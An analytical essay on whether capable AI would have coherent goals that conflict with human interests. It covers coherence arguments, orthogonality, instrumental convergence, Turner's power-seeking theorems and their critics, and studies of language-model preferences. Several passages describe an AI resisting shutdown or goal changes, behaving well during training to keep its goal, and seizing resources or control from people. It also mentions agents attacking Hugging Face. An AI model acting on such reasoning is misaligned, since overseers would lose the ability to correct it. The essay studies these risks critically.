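Kosoy and Shah disagree more about whether powerful AI could do without goals. Kosoy argues that defending the world against dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and that making such plans is almost goal-directed by definition. Shah's counterexample is Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to acquire anything for itself. Kosoy answers that Google Maps works inside a model of the world that people gave it, while a general planner would have to build its own, and any good model would include the fact that resources and survival are useful.

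That last step doesn't follow, because an AI could know that resources are useful without being disposed to seek them, as a historian can understand conquest without attempting it. Kosoy argues more convincingly that leaving the final action to a human provides little protection if people follow an AI's plans without understanding them, because the AI is then in effect acting through them.

### Pressure on weak or conflicting goals

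Grace accepts Shah's construction but thinks people infer too much from it. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. And finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent's actual motives are consistent.

She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their argument eventually and drive off.

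Her example from AI is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for evenings only, when $5 would have bought unrestricted access. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes agreeing to offers, in which case nothing has gone wrong. But if its behaviour comes from dispositions to get a better membership and to save money, and it weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards, and either the assistant or its developers have a reason to correct it.

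Grace also expects that such corrections will tend to make an AI more effective at changing the world. For example, an AI might have no settled view on whether to give between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It will then go after balls much as before, but with less waste. Since AI systems probably start out with ordinary concerns such as money, points or clicks, she thinks few of them would turn into twitching robots.

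Consistent preferences aren't necessarily sensible. An AI that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no reason of its own to change, but its owner may want to change it. If the owner would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have.

Grace acknowledges that if a system has nothing like preferences, the pressure toward coherence may have nothing to act on. She also notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. Finally, she is unsure whether an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards. An agent with circular preferences can rank any option above any other by following the circle far enough, so its preferences would support bad reforms as readily as good ones.

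The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected, in reply to Grace, that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but she explains what counts as a preference by how the agent tends to behave, which brings back Shah's problem. Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in a computer game, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

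Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that a theory of health points would be a great achievement if it helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide to building an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. He thinks utility functions are similarly unhelpful for understanding how an AI's concepts and drives would work together. This is a fair criticism of using utility theory to predict what is inside an AI. It is weaker against the gym example, because the owner would see the waste even without a theory of preference.

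Shah replied that Grace had started with an agent that already cares about things. He thinks her argument works for such an agent if those things are fairly simple, but he had been attacking the inference from "superintelligent" to "cares about something". He thought it was questionable whether GPT-3 cared about anything, and he didn't think anyone could have known in advance that programs without goals would never reach general intelligence.

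Grace then separated weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if it has some sort of drive towards something at least some of the time, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. On her account, coherence pushes systems from weak goals towards strong ones, but something else has to supply the weak goals. Shah agreed, and later approved the summary by AI Impacts. Neither claimed to know how strong the push is. It might begin as soon as a system has the faintest goal, or it might matter only for systems already close to single-minded.

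### Where the goals could come from

One possible source is simplicity. Suppose a machine receives one of two signals at each step. After 300 steps there are about 2 × 10^90 possible sequences of signals, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No physical machine could store a separate, arbitrary response to each, so every real machine has to follow a much shorter rule. This rules out nearly all the bizarre agents that the mathematics allows. But it doesn't rule out the twitching robot, as Shah noted, because "twitch at random" is a very short rule.

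Simplicity is a more useful test of whether attributing goals to a system helps explain its behaviour. The utility function that fits the twitching robot is as long as a full record of the robot's behaviour, so it predicts nothing beyond that record. Stockfish's values for a win, a draw and a loss form a very short description that helps predict its moves in new positions. Shah similarly concedes that if developers built an AI that stored a utility function and calculated with it, he would usually expect goal-directed behaviour, because a function short enough to store would have to be fairly simple.

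Training is a more direct source. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes those that led to reward more likely. Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that Shah's construction leaves this out. If reward depends on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles will score worse, and a preference for some pointless history of circular trades wouldn't survive training. He thinks evolution similarly produced animals that mostly behave as if they rank what they want. For an AI example, he cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. He thinks agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

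This is a good reason to expect AI systems to steer towards outcomes, but it is a claim about how developers train AI and doesn't follow from the coherence theorems. Shah had already allowed for such arguments. He has since written that deep reinforcement learning is likely to produce strongly goal-directed systems, though not beyond reasonable doubt.

Another participant in the debate illustrated the gap with a stock-market game in a school. The pupils don't care about finishing the term with pretend money. They want the share prices to match their favourite funny numbers, such as 666, so they pass up easy profits. Someone replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that traders who wanted profits would then set the prices. That is probably right, but those traders would replace the pupils without making them any more interested in money. Developers also replace AI systems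 that fail at their tasks, so the remaining systems will be good at whatever developers measure, but we can't infer from this how far their goals extend beyond it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. An AI could not start a company and run it for years by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. He thinks only two explanations are realistic. Either the AI searches for actions that will bring about a future it favours, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do, or it imitates people who already know what to do. Language models, in his view, get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and he doesn't expect imitation to make them ruthless.

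Byrnes thinks imitation can't lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years, and asks whether they would develop new sciences, as humans did without outside help. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. He concludes that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that after enough centuries this selection would far outweigh whatever they had learned from people.

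Readers raised two good objections. The first is that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so Byrnes's division between searchers and imitators may already be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution to a long-standing open problem in mathematics suggests either that imitation can go further than he thinks or that reinforcement learning now contributes more. The second is that people invent things by looking for what works, yet most of them are not ruthless, and a good enough imitation of people might share both traits. Byrnes answers that a language model can imitate a man before and after he spends a month learning a subject, but not the learning itself. His argument is a thought experiment that depends heavily on this claim.

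Even if training on outcomes produces goals, they might not outlast the task. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. One model might aim only to pass those tests, while another might aim to have as much code as possible pass tests over the coming decade. Both have a reason to pass today's tests, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish them. If the second model spends time preparing for later tasks and passes 78 tests out of 100 instead of 80, training will favour the first. But if the second model can foresee this, it has a reason to put all its effort into the current task until training is over.

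The difference also shrinks as tasks get longer. A model whose preferences concern only its current task has little use for extra computers if the task takes an hour, but if the task is to run a business for five years, the model needs power, money and freedom from interruption for all that time.

### Must an AI's goals stay fixed?

A model that behaves well in training so that its long-term goal won't be changed is protecting that goal. Omohundro argued that goal-directed systems would generally protect their goals. For example, Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi might expect to produce a trillion more digits next year. If its developers switched its goal to calculating the digits of another number, it would produce no more digits of pi. By its present goal, a trillion digits is far better than none, so it would have a strong reason to prevent the switch.

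The argument assumes that the machine judges a change by the goal it has before the change. If it used the goal it would have afterwards, it could do better by adopting a goal that is already satisfied. Researchers call this self-deception wireheading. Shah cites Daniel Dewey's proposal to avoid it by having the machine evaluate each change with its existing utility function. But this also gives the machine a reason to resist people's attempts to correct it.

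In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod objects that none of this explains how a machine with a fixed goal would arise. The post describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions, which training strengthens or weakens. This view comes from shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how learning systems acquire values. Evolution offers some support. Fear, play and friendship probably spread among mammals because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but people value friendship for its own sake, and more in some settings than others, without calculating its effect on how many descendants they will have. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation, and asks those who expect fixed goals to explain why neither animals nor large AI models seem to have them.

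Omohundro's argument can even support DragonGod's position. An agent with many context-dependent values would lose most of them if it rebuilt itself around a single goal, so by its present standards it has a reason not to. DragonGod asks readers whether they would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function, and most people would presumably refuse. One commenter who thinks AI agents will be goal-directed agrees that such agents could resolve conflicts among the things they care about most without ever adopting a single utility function for everything.

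Others replied that an agent could keep its own mixed values and still build a separate machine with a fixed goal. It could have a capable system propose plans, score each plan against the goal and carry out the best one. DragonGod answered that developers don't know how to design a mind to specification and can only train one and see what emerges. The critics replied that developers might learn how within a few years, or that AI might learn for them. This seems right, because nothing in shard theory makes such a machine impossible. But the prediction then depends on somebody choosing to build one, and an agent that cares about many things would have good reason not to.

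## Why would an AI's goals conflict with human interests?

People would have nothing to fear from a highly capable AI with coherent preferences about the state of the world if it wanted what they want, or if none of its goals gave it a reason to interfere with them. Defenders of the risk argument reject the first possibility in premise 4, which they support with the orthogonality thesis. They argue against the second by appealing to instrumental convergence, the thesis that even an AI with a harmless goal can have reasons to seek survival and resources. Bostrom gave both theses their usual form. Critics think much less follows from them than the risk argument needs.

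### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, with a possible agent at almost every point. This is plausible if "intelligence" is meant in the narrow sense, since skill at planning routes is as useful to a getaway driver as to an ambulance driver.

Intelligence may not be enough to make a machine work out what is right and want to do it, though some people expect it would be. If David Hume was correct that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, knowing what is right would not be enough. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because a machine's other desires might override its moral beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on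 a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. A machine whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a machine that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this has to say that there is some goal no efficient machine could have. A human society that badly wanted to build a machine with that goal would then have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources, which is very hard to believe about a goal like making paperclips.

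The weak claim, that a highly intelligent AI could have harmful goals, is well supported, but it doesn't show that such an AI is likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy in practice. He also makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That made sense for programmers who write goals down, because pi is much easier to define than welfare. It is less obvious for developers who train a neural network on examples and scores. Armstrong points out that developers will aim for a small subset of possible goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't produce good ones.

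### From counting sand to acquiring resources

One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The goal sounds harmless. But if the AI is capable enough to plan ahead, it has reasons to want several other things:

1. If someone switches it off, it will probably count fewer grains, so it has a reason to keep running.
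2. If someone gives it a different goal, it will stop counting, so it has a reason to prevent that too.
3. Better methods would make the count faster and more accurate, so it has a reason to improve its own thinking and its technology.
4. Sensors, computers and electricity would all help, so it has a reason to acquire them.
5. People might interrupt it, and they use land, energy and materials that it could use, so it may have a reason to get them out of the way.

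An AI's goals could conflict with human interests even if it didn't fear death or dislike anyone. Good behaviour early on doesn't rule out conflict later. Bostrom notes that a machine that calculates pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits, and turn on them once it expected to do better without them.

A limited goal doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Imagine an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that it really has. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009, and so on without end. With no penalty for checking, the AI never stops. If each check carries a penalty equal to a one-in-a-million loss in the chance of success, the AI stops after three,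 because a fourth would gain only 0.0000009. Even a penalty this small is enough to limit the AI, but someone has to add it, because an AI that cares only about 32 paperclips has no other use for its time or electricity.

Bostrom adds several qualifications. Without efficient technology, an agent may gain too little from acquiring more resources to justify the effort. If it has equally powerful rivals, they may have already taken everything. Software that can copy itself needn't protect any particular computer. An agent might even change its own goals, for example to convince others that it will keep a promise.

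*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, raises a more basic objection to the second step, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if that is right, a machine that judges changes by its present goal, as Omohundro assumed, would still tend to keep that goal.

### Three chances in four

The sand-counter is one hand-picked case. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a result about goals in general. Alex Turner, the lead author, later helped to develop shard theory, and Rohin Shah is a co-author.

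A small example contains the main idea. An agent can stop, which leads to outcome S, or continue, after which it can choose any of three outcomes, A, B and C. Nobody knows what the agent values, so draw a value for each outcome independently from the same distribution, and assume that there are no ties. The agent continues if the best of A, B and C is worth more than S. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so

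P(continue) = 3/4.

Counting the rankings gives the same answer. Four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways, and S comes first in six of them, so the other 18 favour continuing. If continuing leads to n outcomes instead of three, the probability that the agent prefers to continue is n/(n + 1), which is 91 per cent for ten outcomes and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. The agent in this example usually continues because its favourite outcome is usually one that continuing leads to, not because it has a survival instinct.

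Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. In the example, if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, S is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of A, B and C is worth 3/4, so continuing gives the agent more power.

Their theorems don't need random draws, because "most" goals here means most of the ways to rearrange any one goal's values. For example, an agent that assigns 10 to S and 0 to everything else stops. But the 10 could go in four places, and in the other three the agent continues. The original result guaranteed only that at least half of these rearrangements favour keeping options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters for one small environment. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps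 one goal in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The theorems hold under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent attaches its values to states and behaves optimally, so it always does what is best by those values.
- The futures that become available if it continues include a copy of those available if it stops. In other words, relabelling the states would turn the second set into part of the first.
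- For the broad result that covers games like Pac-Man, the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future.

The last condition matters a lot. Suppose continuing leads first to a corridor, then to A, B or C. An agent that cares only about its next step compares S with the corridor, so the chance that it continues falls to one half.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that an agent will take resources from others. Their theorems don't prove it, and the researchers say they don't yet understand when power-seeking disempowers others. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good goal, so real goals are not a random sample.

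### Turner's second thoughts

Turner became much more critical of the work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his earlier post about the results (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of environment they cover). He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of giving AI the right goals, because he thought it gave a very unrealistic picture of reward. The theorems describe an agent that does whatever earns the most reward. In real training, developers use reward as a signal to adjust a network, and the finished system may not be trying to get it, just as a dog trained with biscuits may not be trying to get as many biscuits as possible.

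The follow-up with Tadepalli addresses part of this problem, the objection that trained systems are never optimal. Its result covers many ways of making decisions besides optimal ones, including some that are random or depend on what the agent has learned. They must be "retargetable", which means that changing some setting can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. If more outcomes require staying on than switching off, more settings will lead the agent to stay on. The result doesn't establish which settings training will produce.

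### Useful, wanted and wanted at any price

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people conflate three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if it succeeded. The risk argument depends on the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

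He thinks we can learn little about what a real agent will do by counting rearranged goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three-quarters of the ways to rearrange these numbers would make a crime his top choice, as in the example with S, A, B and C. But it would be absurd to conclude that he was lucky not to become a criminal, or that adding a fourth crime to the list would make him more dangerous. An AI's training, like his upbringing, doesn't assign values at random.

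Another of Thorstad's examples uses the counting argument's own reasoning to undermine it. The example replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland offers ten outcomes and the rest of the world offers three, a dream comes first in ten-thirteenths of the possible rankings, so most agents should choose to go there forever. A defender would naturally reply that a sensible agent would give the dreams similar values because they are so alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to that reply, but it gives up the assumption that each outcome's value is drawn independently, and the original conclusion about shutdown relied on that assumption too.

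The counting argument refutes the idea that only a machine with a survival instinct would avoid being switched off. But it is a weak forecast of what trained systems will want, and Thorstad's criticisms of it seem right. They don't apply to the sand-counter, though, because that case doesn't depend on counting goals. A defender can cite MIRI's point that companies want AI to finish long projects, which usually go better with more resources and fewer interruptions. Thorstad can then ask why an AI trained to do this would lack all the values that keep people from robbing banks. The dispute is then about what else the AI would learn from training.

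Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a similar position by studying agents with randomly chosen desires. These agents are somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom predicted, towards preserving their desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some bias towards keeping options open, but that disempowering people might close options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that without more substantial assumptions about what an AI wants, nobody can show that it will seek power in a harmful way. Defenders can accept this, since MIRI's argument already assumes an AI that keeps steering towards one long-term outcome. But they then have to defend that assumption, and can't claim that the danger follows from intelligence alone.

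### When power is easy to rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because someone who doesn't know an agent's goals often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, if an AI had to choose between controlling a laboratory and controlling a bank, the laboratory would be more useful if the AI wanted to cure a disease, and the bank if it wanted to buy land.

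The problem largely disappears if the AI could control both the laboratory and the bank, along with nearly everything else. Whatever it wanted, it would then have at least as much power as it would with either one alone. Tarsney accordingly thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. His doubts are therefore hard to use against the risk argument, which concerns exactly such agents. The thesis may also predict little about weaker systems, whose behaviour may in turn be a poor guide to what stronger ones would do.

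Even an agent that could take everything might not want to. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. A state may give a little weight to the welfare of people in other countries. One reply is that states also hold back because war is expensive and dangerous, and it might be neither for a superintelligence. The comparison still raises the question of how much weight a superintelligence would have to give human welfare to keep it from taking everything.

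Whether an AI would take control from humans to pursue its goals depends on how it values further success. Suppose it values its first new factory at 1 and the loss of human control at −1,000. If every further factory is worth as much as the first, the AI will take control in exchange for 1,001 factories. If each factory adds less than the one before, so that no number of them is worth more than 500 in total, it won't take control for any number of factories. Thorstad calls the first case "rapid swamping" and sees no good argument that developers will build systems with such goals. Those who expect AI goals to conflict with human interests can point out that nobody yet knows how to check a neural network for such goals.

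### Could forming a goal make an AI ethical?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that coherence might lead a superintelligence towards ethics. He uses "coherence" to mean that an agent's beliefs and goals all support one another and are all open to revision, which is more than having preferences that fit a utility function.

Petersen begins with the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is less simple than it looks. It is unclear whether paperclips include staples, clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody could use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal is. It can't test a final goal against a further goal, because the further goal would then be the final one. He suggests that it would look for the interpretation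 that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

Petersen next argues that a coherent agent has to treat its future selves as partners. The philosopher Sharon Street gives Parfit's Tuesday man a female counterpart, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. If software can copy and divide itself, no sharp line separates its future selves from its descendants. By the same reasoning, Petersen thinks, the machine would see its designers as predecessors whose intentions help define its goal, and would see no sharp line between them and everyone else. Forming goals by reconciling everybody's goals is very close to ethics.

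Petersen gives this only about a 30 per cent chance of being right. He grants that an AI with a precisely specified goal would have nothing to work out. He also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

The weakest step in Petersen's argument is probably the one from future selves back to designers. An agent that wants to achieve its goal has a reason to cooperate with successors that share it, because they will help, but it has no similar reason to serve its predecessors. Adult children often understand exactly what their parents hoped for and choose something else. Training could also give a machine a complicated goal without any reasoning about what the goal should be, as evolution gave people complicated tastes. Petersen discusses reinforcement learning, and thinks that a machine with many reward signals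 would have to balance them by coherence reasoning. But balancing its own rewards doesn't require it to consider anyone else's. His argument would be stronger for an AI whose developers deliberately left its goal open and told it to find out what people want.

### Goals that leave people alone

An AI could also have goals that are neither for people nor against them. Whether such goals are safe depends mostly on whether more resources would help achieve them. Stockfish, which ranks only chess results, has no use for more land or electricity. A machine whose goal is to finish one calculation by five o'clock has some use for more computers until then, but not afterwards. Thorstad describes an agent that prefers being shut down to any other outcome it could bring about. It has no reason to resist being switched off, although it might misbehave to make someone do it.

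The pi calculator is equally indifferent to people, but it always has a use for more matter and energy. What it would do with the Earth is still uncertain, because space contains far more of both, and Bostrom thinks mature technology could collect them with little effort using self-copying probes. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that could use the rest would lose very little by leaving people this share, so even a slight concern for them might be enough for it to do so.

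But if the AI doesn't care about humans at all, even a tiny gain is a reason to take that share too. Until it can expand into space, Earth's resources are all it has, and leaving them alone would mean giving up much more. Indifference is therefore dangerous in a capable agent with an open-ended goal, and much less dangerous in one whose goal is narrow or brief.

### Goals learned from human text

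Language models learn from an enormous record of what people care about, so their goals may well concern people and be mostly benign. This would fit premise 3 (that an AI's preferences concern the world people live in) but contradict premise 4.

The classic examples of training gone wrong involve much simpler systems. Thorstad describes one that developers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of one face of the red block, so it turned the block on its side. A third learned to open chests with keys, then kept collecting keys for their own sake in a place that had plenty of them. He thinks a model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes.

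For example, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he took from Stuart Russell. The model refused and explained that the point was to save lives and reduce suffering. The clumsy instruction didn't mislead it, because it could tell what someone giving that instruction would want.

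This is a good answer to the worry that a superintelligence would misunderstand its instructions, but many defenders of the risk argument have a different worry. They expect a superintelligence to understand what people want and to want something else, which the orthogonality thesis allows. OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why people disapprove of breaking into other companies' computers. One refusal in a conversation is weak evidence about what a model would do with a real laboratory.

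Human text isn't purely benign either. Armstrong observes that human motives include those of saints, firefighters and serial killers, and that people once enjoyed public executions. A model trained on human text could imitate any of these people, so its goals depend heavily on which character later training selects, and how reliably. Still, learning from people makes a model less likely to be completely indifferent to them, since nearly everything people write is about things they care about.

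Thorstad is also right that a goal can be slightly wrong without being catastrophic. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it unless it cared so much that nothing else could outweigh that concern.

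## Do today's AI systems have consistent preferences?

Language models may have picked up mostly benign concerns from human text, but it would be odd to call these concerns goals if a model's choices reversed from one day to the next. According to Premise 2 of the risk argument, an AI far more capable than people would have coherent preferences. Nobody can test such an AI yet, but researchers can check whether the choices of today's models fit a single utility function, and whether the fit improves as models become more capable.

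### From choices to utilities

Much of the current debate began with *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which one the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers asked about each pair several times, swapped the order of the options, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

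Models often choose differently on different attempts, so a plain ranking would lose information. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool from psychology in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average from one choice to the next. If the utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx², and likewise for y, then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

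where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The square root is then 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the language model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. If both variances were 2, the square root would be 2 and the figure would fall to 69 per cent. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the counts.

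If even the best-fitting utilities (numbers for how much a model values each outcome) match its choices badly, the choices probably don't come from a single scale. Mazeika and colleagues measured this mismatch and found that it had a correlation of −0.767 with a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A single set of utilities thus described the choices of higher-scoring models more accurately. The researchers also report that larger models have more transitive and more complete preferences, and that models value a gamble at close to its expected utility. They use the fitted utilities to infer some disturbing exchange rates, such as a willingness to trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania.

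The correlation is weaker evidence of coherent values than it looks, because the loss also depends on how decisively a model chooses. A model indifferent between all outcomes would be perfectly coherent, since giving every outcome the same utility would fit its preferences. But it would choose each option half the time, so even the best prediction of its choices would have a loss of 0.69. If a model follows its ranking 95 per cent of the time, the loss can be as low as 0.20. Better models may therefore have lower losses partly because they choose more decisively.

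A forced choice also can't show that preferences are complete in the sense that matters for money pumps. The collector who had no preference between an egg and an album, even with a dollar added to the egg, would still have to answer A or B.

The basic finding still holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing overall, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

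### Choosing a task and then doing it

All these choices were hypothetical. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what someone says they would choose, from revealed preferences, what they choose when they have to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested revealed preferences in 20 models from ten developers. Each model chose one of two tasks and then had to start doing it. Some tasks were questions like those people post on Quora, and others were professional work from nine sectors of the economy. Another experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job.

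The models had some unexpected preferences. They chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They avoided questions when the asker would not want to hear the honest answer. Nearly all of them liked questions that invited the kind of abstract musings they produce when they can write whatever they want. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers trained many of these preferences deliberately, since companies want AI that will do dull work.

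The measure of coherence was how often a model's choices among three tasks formed a cycle. On the questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between cycle frequency and a general index of benchmark performance.

Decisiveness affects this measure too. A model that ranks A above B above C and follows its ranking in 90 per cent of choices will produce a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. If it chooses at random, the figure rises to 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models also tended to have stronger preferences (r = 0.51), which could explain some of the fall in cycles.

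The evidence from professional tasks is weaker. After the researchers removed models that had a strong bias towards the first or second option listed, the correlation between capability and cycles was only −0.25. With 13 models left, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance 42 per cent of the time. Removing such models weakened the correlation on questions only slightly, to −0.60.

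### The order of the options

Position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, can be very large. When Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, had to choose between two equally attractive professional tasks, the odds that it would pick the first were 257 to 1. Models that reason before answering are usually less biased. Given two equally attractive professional tasks, a model with the average bias for its group would pick the favoured position about 64 per cent of the time if it always or sometimes reasons, and 92 per cent of the time if it doesn't.

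If the order of the options is random, a model that always picks the first one will produce cycles in a quarter of all triplets, even though it has no preferences among the tasks. Wang and colleagues count these cycles as incoherence regardless of their source. This is reasonable, because a dealer could exploit such a model by listing his offers in the right order. But if cycles become rarer because position affects better models less, that doesn't show that better models have more consistent values.

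Mazeika and colleagues dealt with position bias by averaging over both orders, so a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent. However, averaging can also create consistency that was never there, as in this made-up example:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Reversed order | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

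With the original order, the model usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. With the reversed order, it usually chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. The average looks like a mild but consistent preference for A over B over C.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real models. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty, which makes 21 pairs in a set. There were 60 sets, one for each combination of model, severity (six levels) and order (two). The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of asking each question many times.

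In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or which choices broke the ranking. In one of these cases, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

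People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options. All five models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning seems to reduce position bias, so these results may exaggerate the problem for the best models as people now use them.

### One ordering or several?

Inconsistent choices can still follow a pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a model may act as if it had several preference orderings, each internally consistent, and used different ones on different occasions. This is like the company board whose three members each had consistent preferences but whose majority votes formed a cycle. If a model picked one member's ranking at random each time, it would choose proposal X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time.

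Chawla and colleagues used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity to test the usual alternative, that a model has a single ordering with some noise. If the model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if it chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A is further above C than B is, so noise should reverse the choice of A over C less often than the choice of B over C.

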